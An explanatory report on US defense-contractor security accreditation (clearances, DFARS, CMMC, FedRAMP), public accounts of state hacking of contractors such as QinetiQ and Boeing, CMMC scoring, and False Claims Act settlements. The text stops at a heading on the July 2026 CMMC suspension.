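# Defense-Sector Security Accreditation and Breaches of Accredited Contractors

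## What are the accreditation regimes, and what does each one promise?

The United States government must share information that foreign intelligence services want in order to buy weapons and much else from private companies. Before a company may hold such information, the government usually requires a finding that the company, its computer system or its building meets a security standard. This finding is an accreditation, though officials call it a certification, an authorization or a clearance, depending on the regime.

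Hackers working for foreign states have broken into accredited companies many times. How much assurance an accreditation gives against such attackers depends first on what the officials or assessors examined, and that varies a good deal between regimes.

Most of the companies concerned belong to the defense industrial base, the private firms that supply goods and services to the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War in official documents since September 2025). There are about 200,000 of these firms, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress. Their work ranges from weapon systems to maintenance, and roughly three-quarters of them are small businesses.

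### Classified systems and ordinary business networks

Classified information is information that officials have formally marked because its release would damage national security. A company may work with it only after the government grants a facility clearance, which is a determination that the company can have access. A company that holds one is called a cleared contractor. It may keep classified files only on separate systems that the government has approved for them, not on its ordinary office computers. This approval is called an authorization to operate, in which an official accepts the system's remaining risk and allows it to run.

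Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, ranks below classified information. Federal regulations define it as information that the government, or someone acting on its behalf, creates or possesses and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to safeguard. A drawing of a weapon component is a standard example. The definition excludes classified information and anything a company keeps in its own systems that it neither received from the executive branch nor made for it. A design that a firm developed for itself and never supplied to the government is therefore not CUI, even if a foreign intelligence service wants it.

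Federal contract information, or FCI, is a less sensitive category. It covers information not meant for the public that the government provides or a company generates under a contract. It excludes payment details and anything the government has already published.

Contractors normally keep CUI and FCI on the same networks they use for email, invoices and shop schedules. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that Allison Giddens, co-owner of the Georgia manufacturer Win-Tech, explained the practical reason to a House subcommittee in November 2026. She said suppliers that do specialized work such as heat treatment need the technical information in engineering drawings, which can't be neatly redacted without removing critical manufacturing details. Contractors therefore send the drawings down the supply chain, and some end up as printouts on the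 shop floor.

"Cleared contractor" describes a company, which may run both a classified system and an ordinary office network. A report that intruders stole data from a cleared contractor can mean that they took CUI from the office network and never reached the classified system. The two are also accredited separately. *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations that governs the Department's program for checking contractors, applies only to "unclassified contractor information systems". A CMMC assessment therefore gives no information about a firm's classified systems, and a facility clearance gives little about its email server.

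### The four regimes side by side

The table compares four regimes: two for contractors' ordinary networks, one for classified work, and one for commercial cloud services. DFARS is the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, the Department's additions to the government's general purchasing rules. FedRAMP is the government's program for authorizing cloud services to hold federal data.

| Regime | Information it protects | Who must comply | Who checks | Result |
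|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance | Classified information | Companies whose government work requires access to it | For the Department's contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Facility clearance, with separate approval for classified systems |
| DFARS cyber clauses | CUI on contractors' own systems | The Department's contractors and subcontractors that handle CUI | Mostly the contractor itself; government assessors check some firms | No certificate; a score in a Department database |
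| CMMC | FCI and CUI on contractors' own systems | Contractors and subcontractors that handle either, except for purely off-the-shelf sales | The company, a private assessor or government assessors, depending on the level | A CMMC Status, such as "Final Level 2 (C3PAO)" |
| FedRAMP | Federal data in commercial clouds | Cloud providers that want to hold it | Independent assessors, then federal officials | Authorization, of which FedRAMP High is the strictest grade |

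The terms in the last column have different meanings. In the CMMC rule, for instance, "accreditation" is a status for the organizations that assess contractors, while a contractor that passes receives a CMMC Status.

### What the contract clause demands and what CMMC adds

A contractor that accepts the central DFARS cyber clause, 252.204-7012, must protect CUI according to NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and report cyber incidents to the Department within 72 hours. (The clause uses the term "covered defense information", which is close to CUI in meaning.) A contractor that stores this information with an outside cloud provider must also ensure that the provider's protection is equivalent to FedRAMP's Moderate baseline, which is less strict than High.

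The clause does not require an inspection before a company signs the contract, so it may take on the obligation and then discover how far its network falls short.

CMMC was the Department's answer to that, and the great majority of its requirements already existed. The Department states in the rule that the program "provides a means of verifying implementation" of those requirements and leaves the duties under clause 7012 unchanged. Only the top level adds requirements, 24 that the Department picked from the 35 in NIST SP 800-172, a supplement that NIST wrote with state-level attackers in mind.

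The levels below come from the 2024 rule, but the Department of War suspended the outside assessments in July 2026, and contractors are assessing themselves for now.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FCI | 15, from a basic clause in federal contracts | The company itself | Every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110, from NIST SP 800-171 | The company itself, or a C3PAO if the CUI is defense-related | Every 3 years |
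| 3 | CUI on the most critical programs | The same 110, plus 24 from NIST SP 800-172 | DIBCAC | Every 3 years |

A C3PAO is a private organization authorized to carry out Level 2 assessments. The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC) is the Department's own assessment team. At every level, a senior company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies. The program manager chooses the level, and the contracting officer writes it into the solicitation.

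A CMMC Status belongs to an information system, not to a company. Under *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025) in the Federal Register, the rule that carried CMMC into contracts, each assessed system receives a ten-character identifier. The contracting officer may not award the contract without finding a current status for every system that will handle FCI or CUI on the job. To an outsider, "the company is at Level 2" therefore means only that at least one of the company's systems is.

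At Levels 2 and 3, a company can win a contract before it meets every requirement. It may hold a conditional status for up to 180 days while it meets the remaining requirements, which it must list in a plan of action and milestones. Level 1 allows no such plan.

Oversight between assessments is also thin. In 2024 the Department proposed requiring contractors to tell the contracting officer about any "lapses in information security" during a contract. It dropped the requirement from the final rule after companies objected that the phrase was unclear and that the 72-hour incident reports were enough. The Department now relies on those reports and the annual affirmations. If a safeguard fails and nobody notices an intrusion, the Department may not learn of the failure until the next affirmation is due, and perhaps not even then.

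### How the regimes accumulated

Facility clearance, the oldest of the four regimes, dates from the Cold War, when most of the secrets it protected were on paper. Protection for unclassified networks came decades later. According to GAO, the Department began working with selected companies in 2007 to protect sensitive information.

By late 2015 the Department had written NIST SP 800-171 into clause 7012, and industry representatives said they needed more time. An interim rule in the Federal Register (2015) gave contractors until December 31, 2017, to comply. In 2019 the Department's inspector general found that contractors were not implementing the requirements consistently. That same year the Department announced CMMC, which was meant to replace a "self-attestation" model, in which companies vouch for themselves, according to *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024)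 in the Federal Register. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, Congress also required the Department to develop a consistent framework for contractors' cybersecurity.

The program then took most of six years to appear in contracts. The Department published an interim rule in September 2020, and many accounts date CMMC from that year. The first version had five levels, which the Department cut to three in November 2021 after complaints about complexity and cost, especially from small firms (HSToday, *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review*, 2026). The final program rule followed in October 2024. The matching contract clause took effect on November 10, 2025, after which contracting officers could refuse an award to a company without the right status. The Department meant to phase in the full program over the next three years.

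These dates mean that any contractor that had an intrusion into its ordinary network before late 2025 was under clause 7012 at most. Such a case can show how well companies defended themselves while they were only promising to comply, but not how well they would have done with a CMMC certificate.

### Compliance and resistance

The attacker at issue is an advanced persistent threat, or APT. The CMMC rule uses NIST's definition of an APT as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that uses several routes of attack (cyber, physical, deception), pursues its objectives repeatedly over a long period, and adapts to defenders' efforts to resist it. In practice this is usually a state service. The definition depends on behavior as much as on skill. An APT keeps returning to its chosen target, whereas a criminal gang that fails at one company will generally try an easier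 one.

The question is whether holding an accreditation changes the probability that such an attacker gets the protected information out. Answering it requires comparing the same company with and without the accreditation, facing the same attacker. Comparing accredited firms with unaccredited ones is a poor substitute, because firms with the most sensitive work are more likely both to need an accreditation and to attract a state service. Accredited firms could therefore suffer more intrusions than others even if accreditation helped every one of them.

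Persistent attackers make this a harder test than it may look. Suppose a company's security measures cut the chance that any single attempt succeeds from 10 percent to 5 percent. That halves the risk from a criminal who tries once. But an attacker who makes fifty independent attempts still succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent, compared with 1 − 0.90⁵⁰, or more than 99 percent, without the measures. These numbers are invented and real attempts are not independent, but the example shows how the same improvement can help a lot against one kind of attacker and very little against another.

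The rule defines a CMMC assessment as testing or evaluating whether controls are in place, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome "with respect to meeting the security requirements". Controls are therefore judged against a list of requirements, and the definition does not call for a simulated attack. The Department claims only that the program gives "increased assurance" that contractors will adequately safeguard FCI and CUI. An authorization to operate promises even less, since the official who signs it acknowledges that some risk remains. In September 2026, Kirsten Davies, the Department's chief information officer, said that CMMC needed to be more dynamic and less focused on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

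A company that leaves known holes open is presumably still easier to breach than one that closes them, and state intelligence services use easy ways in when they find them. How much the controls help against an attacker that can look for another way in is an empirical question that a completed assessment does not settle.

Whether a company honored its contract is a separate legal question. On November 3, 2026, the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, two related aerospace contractors, under the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies for billing the government dishonestly. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government alleged that between January 2018 and October 2024 the companies sought payment for work for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA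 while knowing that they had not met their cybersecurity obligations. It also alleged that they lacked proper security plans for their systems for long periods, and that for about twenty months they kept engineering documents with a cloud provider without ensuring that the provider met the FedRAMP Moderate standard.

The government did not identify any cyberattack or data breach. It did not need to, because its case rested on what the companies had promised and then billed for.

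## How have state intruders taken data from defense contractors?

Contractors seldom publish accounts of their own breaches, so most public information about them comes from court filings, government advisories, leaked emails and officials who talk to reporters anonymously. These sources vary widely in detail. The cases below run from 2007 to early 2022, before CMMC appeared in contracts.

### Joint Strike Fighter data

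In April 2009 Gorman, Cole and Dreazen reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that computer spies had broken into the Joint Strike Fighter project, which produced the F-35 and, at $300 billion, was the costliest weapons program in the Defense Department's history. They cited current and former officials who said the intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the aircraft's design and electronics. The break-ins began in 2007, according to a later summary in The Conversation, *Hacking the secrets of Australia's Joint Strike Fighter*.

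The intruders reportedly exploited weaknesses in the networks of two or three companies that were helping to build the Joint Strike Fighter. Scientific American's *Unknown hackers steal details on U.S. Joint Strike Fighter project* reports that they took data on in-flight maintenance diagnostics but could not reach the most sensitive material, on flight controls and sensors, because it was on computers with no internet connection. Discover's *Hackers Infiltrate Pentagon's $300 Billion Fighter Jet Project* adds that they encrypted the files as they removed them. Investigators may be able to measure how much encrypted data left a network, but they can't read it, so nobody could say exactly which files the "several terabytes" included.

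US officials reportedly traced the hackers to China. The Chinese embassy denied it, and outside experts pointed out that attackers can disguise their location. Hours after the story appeared, a Pentagon spokesman said he was "not aware of any specific concerns", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did hackers break into a top-secret USAF program?*

A named official gave better evidence four years later. In June 2013 Frank Kendall, then the Department's head of acquisitions, told a Senate hearing that he was reasonably confident that classified F-35 information was well protected, but "not at all confident" about the unclassified information. He said much of the unclassified information was being stolen at the time, according to Alexander's Reuters report, *Theft of F-35 data let rivals catch up*. Breaking Defense (2013) also took Kendall's remarks to mean that the thieves had taken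 unclassified data from contractors' computers but had not reached the military's classified files. Kendall worried that the thefts let rivals develop their own stealth aircraft faster, even without the classified data.

### Three years inside QinetiQ North America

The most detailed account of a contractor breach exists because hackers also broke into one of the firms investigating it. QinetiQ North America, the US arm of a British company, worked on drones, military robots, software and secret satellites. In 2010 it hired HBGary, a small California security firm, to help find intruders in its network. In 2011 the hacker group Anonymous broke into HBGary and leaked its files, including hundreds of emails and dozens of reports about QinetiQ.

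Riley and Elgin (2013) reconstructed the case in the Bloomberg article *China Cyberspies Outwit U.S. Stealing Military Secrets*, using those files and interviews with more than a dozen people. Former HBGary executives confirmed that the documents were authentic, as did Christopher Day, who had worked on the case for another security firm, Terremark. The consultants who wrote the documents had an incentive to blame the client and each other, and they did, so their counts of machines and files are more reliable than their opinions.

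QinetiQ evidently held a facility clearance. It advertised for programmers who already had top secret clearances, and a proxy board oversaw the company, an arrangement the government uses to let foreign-owned firms do classified work.

QinetiQ's first warning came in December 2007, when an agent of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service told the company that two people at its offices in McLean, Virginia, were losing confidential data from their laptops. The agent had come across the stolen data in another investigation and told QinetiQ as a courtesy. US intelligence had tracked the hackers since at least 2002, but the agent did not tell QinetiQ who they were. The agent also did not disclose that they were attacking other contractors, which was classified.

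QinetiQ hired a forensics expert, Brian Dykstra, and gave him four days to investigate. He warned in his report that the company was probably not seeing the full extent of the intrusion. In January 2008, NASA reported that hackers had tried to get into its systems from a QinetiQ computer. QinetiQ treated the attacks of the next several months as isolated incidents.

Over about two and a half years, the intruders gathered more than 13,000 internal passwords and searched servers for details of how the company was organized. They concentrated at first on the division in Waltham, Massachusetts, that made robots and drones. Over 251 days in 2009, they copied files from at least 151 machines and stole 20 gigabytes by sending it out in small packets. That averages about 80 megabytes a day, which would be easy to miss in an engineering firm's ordinary traffic.

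In March 2010 the intruders signed in through QinetiQ's remote access system with the stolen password of a network administrator in Albuquerque. The password was enough because QinetiQ did not use two-factor authentication, which also requires a one-time code. Mandiant, a security firm, had found this weakness months earlier and recommended a fairly cheap fix, but a person familiar with its report said QinetiQ ignored the advice. In four days the intruders went through at least 14 servers. They also got into the computer of QinetiQ's technology control officer in Huntsville, Alabama, which held a company-wide inventory of sensitive weapons technology and source code.

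Removing the intruders was harder than finding them. In April QinetiQ brought in Terremark and HBGary, which installed detection software on more than 1,900 computers. The software failed to load on at least a third of the machines, and it missed some infections that the investigators already knew about. Employees complained that it slowed their computers, and they began deleting it with the approval of the company's IT staff. By mid-June the investigators believed the network was clean. In early September the FBI called to say that QinetiQ was losing data again, and the investigators soon found malicious software that had been on the network since 2009.

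Terremark concluded that fall that a group called the Comment Crew had targeted QinetiQ since 2007 and had operated in its networks continuously since at least 2009. Mandiant later identified the group as Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. According to eWeek, HBGary had linked one of the intruders' remote-control programs to the same group and described it as a known variety that the attackers had customized from source code. A 2008 investigation found that Russian hackers had also been stealing QinetiQ's secrets for more than two and a half years through a secretary's computer, which they had set up to send data directly to a server in Russia.

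The material stolen from QinetiQ included source code and engineering data for robots. The intruders also targeted at least 17 people who worked on a maintenance system for the Army's combat helicopters. The system's databases held flight hours, performance and other details of individual aircraft. A single unnamed source familiar with the inquiry told Riley and Elgin that military investigators had traced a breach of the Army's Redstone Arsenal back to QinetiQ, whose engineers shared a network with the base.

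QinetiQ kept its government business despite the hacking. Its proxy board heard several briefings on the intrusions, and the FBI and the Pentagon both investigated. In 2012 the company won a $4.7 million cybersecurity contract from the Transportation Department. The Project On Government Oversight published *Company Hit By Chinese Hackers Still a Trusted Fed Supplier* the following year.

### How Su Bin chose Boeing's files

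The QinetiQ documents record what the defenders saw, while the Su Bin case shows the thieves' side, because prosecutors had their emails. Su was a Chinese citizen who lived partly in Canada and owned an aviation business. In March 2016 he pleaded guilty to conspiring with two people in China to break into the networks of US companies, including Boeing, and to export what they found. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin* sets out the facts he admitted.

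The three men divided the work. Su advised on which people, companies and technologies to target. One of the others broke into a company's computers and emailed Su lists of the files he could reach. Su, who knew the industry, marked the files worth stealing, and his partner then stole them. Su translated some of the results into Chinese.

Boeing's servers for the C-17, a military transport aircraft, held detailed files needed to make the aircraft's parts. Some of the servers were in Orange County, California. On January 21, 2010, the hacker emailed Su an archive named "C-17 2.rar" and asked which files were important. On January 25, Su returned a list of files and folders with the useful ones marked in yellow.

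The agreed facts do not include how the hacker first got in. In the 2014 criminal complaint, FBI agent Noel Neeman described the group's usual method as an email with a link to malicious code, according to Nextgov's *Chinese man accused of nicking data on C-17 U.S. military cargo plane* (2014). Security Affairs reported that a document the hackers exchanged described a network with 18 domains (separately administered groups of computers), 10,000 PCs and "huge quantities" of defensive equipment, and that they wrote of finding the C-17 files only after "painstaking labor and slow groping".

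In the same correspondence, the hackers claimed to have taken 65 gigabytes of data. They had a motive to exaggerate, since they wrote reports on the value of the stolen data for its intended recipients, and in 2011 Su edited one that sought support for further thefts. The file listings are stronger evidence. Neeman stated that a listing emailed in January 2010 matched the files and folders on Boeing's computers "in extensive detail", according to The Register (2014). The complaint also alleged thefts of data from 32 US projects, including about 220 megabytes that investigators believed related to the F-22 fighter.

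Investigators found no evidence that the C-17 data included classified files. But much of what Su sought was technical data on the US Munitions List, which nobody may export without a license, and the export charge was based on that data. A judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

Boeing is one of the largest defense contractors, and according to the hackers it had plenty of security equipment. The agreed facts do not establish when the company noticed the theft. The conspiracy lasted from October 2008 until the spring of 2014 (May according to the plea agreement, March according to the department's press release), and the charges became public that July.

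### Undersea-warfare data in 2018

In January and February 2018, just after the deadline for contractors to meet NIST SP 800-171, Chinese government hackers broke into the computers of a company that worked for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Rhode Island, according to officials who spoke to *The Washington Post*. The officials did not name the company. SecurityWeek reported that investigators had told the newspaper the hackers belonged to a Guangdong province division of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

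The intruders took 614 gigabytes of material covering a closely held project called Sea Dragon, signals and sensor data, information from submarine radio rooms about cryptographic systems, and the electronic warfare library of the Navy's submarine development unit, according to the opening of the *Post* story as HSToday carried it. Officials said the Sea Dragon material included plans for a submarine-launched supersonic anti-ship missile. The newspaper withheld some details at the Navy's request.

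The stolen data was all on the contractor's unclassified network, according to Defense News' *Chinese hackers steal sensitive Navy program data* (2018). Officials also thought that the data could count as classified when viewed as a whole, according to The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Hackers Steal Trove of U.S. Navy Sub Data* (2018). This can happen even if the contractor handles every document correctly, because officials decide whether a document is classified mostly by what is in it. A contractor that works on one program for years may collect thousands of properly unclassified files on a network that needs only the protection required for CUI, and an intruder who copies them all can combine them.

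Officials evidently learned of this breach within about five months, because the press had the story by June 8. A contractor's duty to report incidents doesn't help when the company fails to notice them, and at QinetiQ outsiders usually noticed the intrusions.

### Stolen passwords and long stays, 2020 to 2022

The next two accounts come from the government. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies and civilian agencies defend their networks, publishes technical advisories on intrusions, often jointly with the FBI and the National Security Agency.

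*Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Target Cleared Defense Contractor Networks* (CISA advisory AA22-047A, 2022) reports that the FBI, NSA and CISA saw Russian state hackers regularly target cleared contractors from at least January 2020 to February 2022. The contractors, both large and small, worked on weapons, intelligence, aircraft, software and communications. The hackers used tactics the agencies called "common but effective". They guessed passwords on a large scale, sent emails with disguised links, and used stolen passwords together with known flaws in internet-facing systems, such as the remote access software that employees use from home.

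After getting in, the hackers targeted the domain controllers, the servers that check passwords on a corporate network, and copied the account database, which gave them many accounts to use. When some victims reset the passwords of accounts they knew were stolen, the hackers switched to others. In some intrusions, the agencies found no malicious software and judged that the hackers had probably kept their access by logging in as employees. Software that looks for malicious files has little to detect in such cases.

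Intruders stole much of the data from Microsoft 365, the online service where many companies keep email and shared documents. In one case they signed in as a global administrator and gave an application the company already used permission to read users' profiles and inboxes and every page in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service.

The hackers kept their access to multiple networks for at least six months. They took unclassified information, including companies' own technology and export-controlled data. In one 2021 compromise, they removed hundreds of documents about a company's products, its relationships with other countries, and its personnel and legal affairs. The agencies thought this material gave Russia significant insight into weapons development and deployment timelines, and might help it find people to recruit. Email is useful to intruders because engineers discuss unfinished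 work in it, including a program's problems, which are not public even when the contract is.

The second advisory, CISA's *Impacket and Exfiltration Tool Used to Steal Sensitive Information* (AA22-277A), covers one unnamed company in the defense industrial base. CISA helped the company respond from November 2021 to January 2022 and concluded that several advanced persistent threat groups had probably been inside the company's network, some for a long time. CISA did not attribute the activity to any country.

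Its reconstruction follows the intrusion almost month by month:

- In mid-January 2021 intruders reached the company's Microsoft Exchange server, which handled its email. CISA could not determine how. Within four hours they were searching mailboxes, and they were also using an administrator's account that they had taken over.
- In February they returned and spent three days exploring the network through ordinary Windows commands. They gathered sensitive contract files from shared drives, compressed them and split them into pieces of about 3 megabytes. They disguised the compression program by giving it the name of common business software.
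- In early March intruders used four flaws in Exchange to install 17 webshells, small programs that let an attacker control a server through a web page.
- From late July to mid-October they took the remaining sensitive files with a tool called CovalentStealer. It was set up with the locations of this company's documents, and it uploaded the files to a cloud folder on Microsoft OneDrive.
- They still had access in mid-January 2022, probably through legitimate passwords.

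Some of the accounts the intruders used should not have existed or had so much access. One belonged to a former employee. Another was a service account for the company's multifunction printers, and the intruders gave it a role that let it open other people's mailboxes.

CISA began work at the company about ten months after the intruders' first known access, and the intruders kept their access for roughly two more months while the responders were there. The company may have suspected something before it got help, so ten months is an estimate of the time to an organized response and may overstate the time to detection.

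### The cases compared

| Case | Accreditation at the time | Network breached | Information taken | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Strike Fighter, from 2007 | Contractors unnamed; NIST SP 800-171 did not yet exist | Contractors' internet-connected networks | Design, electronics and maintenance data, unclassified by Kendall's account | Unclear; the press reported it about two years after the first break-ins |
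| QinetiQ North America, 2007 to 2010 | Facility clearance | Networks across the company's US divisions | Source code, engineering and robotics data | Outside warning in December 2007; intruders still present in September 2010 |
| Boeing C-17, 2010 | Facility clearance | Company servers with C-17 files | Export-controlled technical data; no evidence of classified files | Unclear; charges became public more than four years later |
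| Navy contractor, 2018 | Contractor unnamed; clause 7012 very probably applied | Unclassified network | Undersea-warfare data, possibly classified in combination | About five months at most |
| Russian campaign, 2020 to 2022 | Facility clearances; clause 7012 for those with the Department's CUI | Office networks and Microsoft 365 | Unclassified proprietary and export-controlled data | Six months or more in several cases |
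| Unnamed defense company, 2021 to 2022 | Clearance not disclosed; clause 7012 probably applied | Office network and email server | Sensitive contract files and email | About ten months until CISA's response began |

QinetiQ, Boeing and the victims of the Russian campaign were all cleared contractors, and their known losses came from networks that their clearances did not cover. A facility clearance therefore did not protect unclassified data from state intruders.

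The public cases don't establish whether intruders also stole data from the separate classified systems. The F-35 account suggests they did not, since the intruders reportedly could not reach the material that was offline. But the government would have good reason to keep a theft from a classified system secret, and according to Riley and Elgin, its damage assessments of the contractor breaches that began in 2007 were classified.

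Readers also can't calculate a breach rate from this table, because it includes only companies known to have lost data. It omits contractors that kept every intruder out and those that haven't yet noticed a theft.

No company in the table is known to have passed a third-party CMMC assessment, so the cases don't show how well certification protects data. The first three cases also predate NIST SP 800-171, which NIST published in 2015. The Navy contractor's case is the closest to a test of the older self-attestation system, because the intrusion began within weeks of the deadline. But officials never named the company, and without its compliance record nobody can tell whether the requirements were inadequate or the company hadn't met them.

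The cases do offer some support for checking contractors' security. NIST SP 800-171 requires multifactor authentication for network access and protection of systems when employees leave. QinetiQ lacked multifactor authentication. At the company in CISA's second advisory, someone logged in with a former employee's account several years after contractors were supposed to comply with the standard. A competent assessor might have caught either problem.

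It is harder to know what the attackers would have done then. In the Russian campaign, the agencies saw the hackers change their methods and look for new ways in as contractors patched the old flaws.

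## How are contractors' security claims checked, and how accurate are they?

Under CMMC Level 2, the Department meant to have outside assessors check most companies that hold defense-related CUI for failings such as QinetiQ's password-only remote access. So far most companies have scored themselves. They use the same requirements and scale as the assessors, so the assessment procedure also defines what a self-reported score should mean.

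### Inside a Level 2 assessment

The 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171 are short and fairly general, so NIST broke them into 320 assessment objectives, statements that an assessor can find true or false. The multifactor authentication requirement has four. The company must have identified its privileged accounts, meaning those with administrators' powers. It must also require a second proof of identity when someone uses one at the machine itself, when someone uses one over the network, and when an ordinary employee signs in over the network.

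Assessors decide whether a contractor meets an objective by examining documents, interviewing staff or testing. They don't accept draft documents as evidence. For multifactor authentication, an assessor might read the sign-in policy, ask an administrator which accounts are exempt, and watch an ordinary employee log in. Assessors choose which methods to use and need not use all three, so two competent assessors may look at different evidence.

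A company meets a requirement only if it satisfies every applicable objective. According to GAO, a certified assessor makes each final determination, though less qualified staff may help. The lead assessor needs at least five years of cybersecurity experience, five of management and three of assessment or audit work. If the company passes, the C3PAO issues the certificate.

### How the score works

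Under the CMMC rule, a company starts with 110 points and loses points for each requirement it has not met. It loses five for a gap that could let an intruder exploit the network or remove CUI, three for a gap with a more confined effect, and one for a gap with a limited or indirect effect. The possible deductions add up to 313, so a company that met none of the requirements would score −203.

Suppose an assessor visits a machine shop that meets everything except the five requirements below.

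| Requirement | What the assessor finds | Points lost | May it stay open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scanning | The shop never scans its systems for known flaws | 5 | No |
| Multifactor authentication | Administrators and remote users have it, but office staff don't | 3 | No |
| Encryption of CUI | The shop encrypts its files with a product that lacks federal validation | 3 | Yes |
| Session lock | Idle workstations stay unlocked | 1 | Yes |
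| Review of logged events | Nobody reconsiders which events the systems should record | 1 | Yes |

The shop loses 13 points and scores 97, well above the 88 (80 percent) needed for conditional status. It still fails because, in general, only one-point requirements may stay open. Encryption without federal validation may also stay open, but a few one-point requirements, such as keeping logs of physical access, must be met from the start.

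If the shop begins scanning and extends multifactor authentication to everyone, its score rises to 105 and it qualifies for conditional status. It then has 180 days to fix the other three items and pass a second check of them, or the status expires.

The total score is a poor guide to how easily state hackers could get in. A company that met every other requirement but let all its employees sign in with only a password would lose five points and score 105 out of 110. It could not pass a CMMC assessment. But the scoring method contractors used before CMMC had no universal passing mark, according to Legal 500, so the same company could have posted its 105 in the Department's database and looked nearly perfect.

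### What happened when someone checked

In 2019, before companies had to post scores, the Defense Department inspector general found that contractors did not implement the requirements consistently. Several lawsuits since then provide more detail about individual companies.

The ILC Dover settlement of November 2026 is the most detailed. The government alleged that outside consultants told ILC in November 2018, and again in September 2024, that its systems lacked dozens of the required controls. By the government's calculation, the consultants' findings amounted to scores of −59 and 21. A score of −59 is 169 points below the maximum of 110, which is possible only because many requirements are worth more than one point. The 2024 score was 80 points higher but still 67 short of the CMMC minimum for conditional status.

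Those scores are hypothetical, however. A company cannot calculate a score without a system security plan, which describes its systems and how it protects them, and the government alleged that ILC lacked one for long periods. It also alleged that one of the two companies had no current assessment on file and that the other had filed a deficient one. The case is therefore better evidence that a contractor can work for years without meeting the requirements than that it inflated a score. ILC did not admit liability.

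According to SecurityWeek, a whistleblower said that MORSECORP, an aerospace engineering company that worked for the Army and Air Force, had overstated its assessment score, had no consolidated security plan and used email services that did not meet the government's requirements. MORSECORP agreed in 2025 to pay $4.6 million.

The same year, Raytheon, its parent RTX and Nightwing, which had taken over one of Raytheon's cybersecurity businesses, agreed to pay $8.4 million in a settlement covering 29 contracts and subcontracts from 2015 to 2021, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The problem therefore extended beyond small companies that couldn't afford security staff. The Justice Department also reached a $1.75 million settlement with Aero Turbine, a California contractor, and the private equity company Gallant Capital Partners, both of which received credit for cooperating.

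These cases can't show how often contractors' scores are false. Accurate scores don't lead to lawsuits, and the settlements cover only a handful of about 200,000 companies. False scores can also go undetected, because they usually come to light only if somebody inside the company reports them. Whistleblowers started the ILC, MORSECORP and Raytheon cases. ILC's was its former director of cybersecurity, who will receive $2.35 million of the settlement, and Raytheon's was a former director of engineering. At a ten-person machine shop, the person who wrote the score may be the only employee who could recognize that it was false.

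### What the False Claims Act tests

A company violates the False Claims Act only if it knowingly misled the government. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so a company can't avoid liability simply by never checking its network's security. The government's case is stronger if the company checked, got a poor result and kept billing, as ILC allegedly did.

The Act therefore targets claims that a company had reason to know were false. A contractor that accurately reports a weak network faces much less legal risk under the Act than one that hides the weakness, though state hackers could break into both networks equally easily. If intruders steal data from a contractor that did meet all 110 requirements, the theft doesn't make its earlier claims false.

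The threat of a lawsuit can still make self-assessments more accurate. A senior official has to sign the annual affirmation, insiders can collect a share of any settlement (about 18 percent in both the ILC and Raytheon cases), and the settlements are large for a small firm. But the penalty comes late. ILC settled almost nine years after the start of the period covered by the government's complaint, enough time for an intruder to have copied its engineering files.

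### Who checks the assessors

The Department wanted C3PAOs to catch such problems before it awarded contracts, but its control over the C3PAOs is mostly indirect. The Cyber AB, a private body that works for the Department under a no-cost contract, authorizes them, publishes the assessment process, enforces a code of conduct and hears appeals that companies and their assessors can't settle. A separate organization trains and certifies individual assessors. In December 2025 the Cyber AB announced that ISACA, a professional association, was taking over that job from the Cyber AB's own subsidiary.

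Before a C3PAO can assess contractors, DIBCAC assesses the C3PAO's own network against the Level 2 requirements. The check matters because an assessor collects descriptions of its clients' defenses and weak points. It establishes that the C3PAO protects its own data but does not test how accurately it assesses other companies. The company under assessment chooses and pays the C3PAO, so a lenient assessor could expect more business, although the code of conduct and the risk of losing authorization discourage leniency.

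In its March 2026 audit, GAO found that the Department had also not documented how it would respond to a shortage of private assessors. Officials said that such factors were outside the Department's control and that they hadn't known they needed to document them. They planned to rely on waivers, but GAO pointed out that frequent waivers would undermine the program's purpose. The Department's memo also ruled out waivers where a cleared contractor had to do the work, so subcontractors on those jobs would need certificates even if no assessor was available.

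As of December 2025, the Cyber AB had authorized 92 C3PAOs, and 633 people had qualified as certified assessors, 290 of them as leads. Magna5's *The CMMC Pause is Not a Pass* (2026) reports that the government has cited more than 100,000 companies in need of assessments. If all of them needed an outside assessor once every three years, each C3PAO would have to finish about 360 assessments a year, or seven a week, and each lead assessor would have to head more than two a week.

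That calculation overstates the immediate problem, since the Department planned to phase in the requirement over three years as contracts came up. Magna5 also says that many C3PAOs had gone months with open capacity because contractors weren't ready for assessment. Magna5 sells help with readiness, so it has a reason to stress that explanation. But both accounts can be true, because companies that put off an assessment until a contract requires one leave assessors idle now and overwhelm them later.

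GAO recommended that the Department assess these outside factors and plan for them, and the Department agreed.

### The suspension of July 2026

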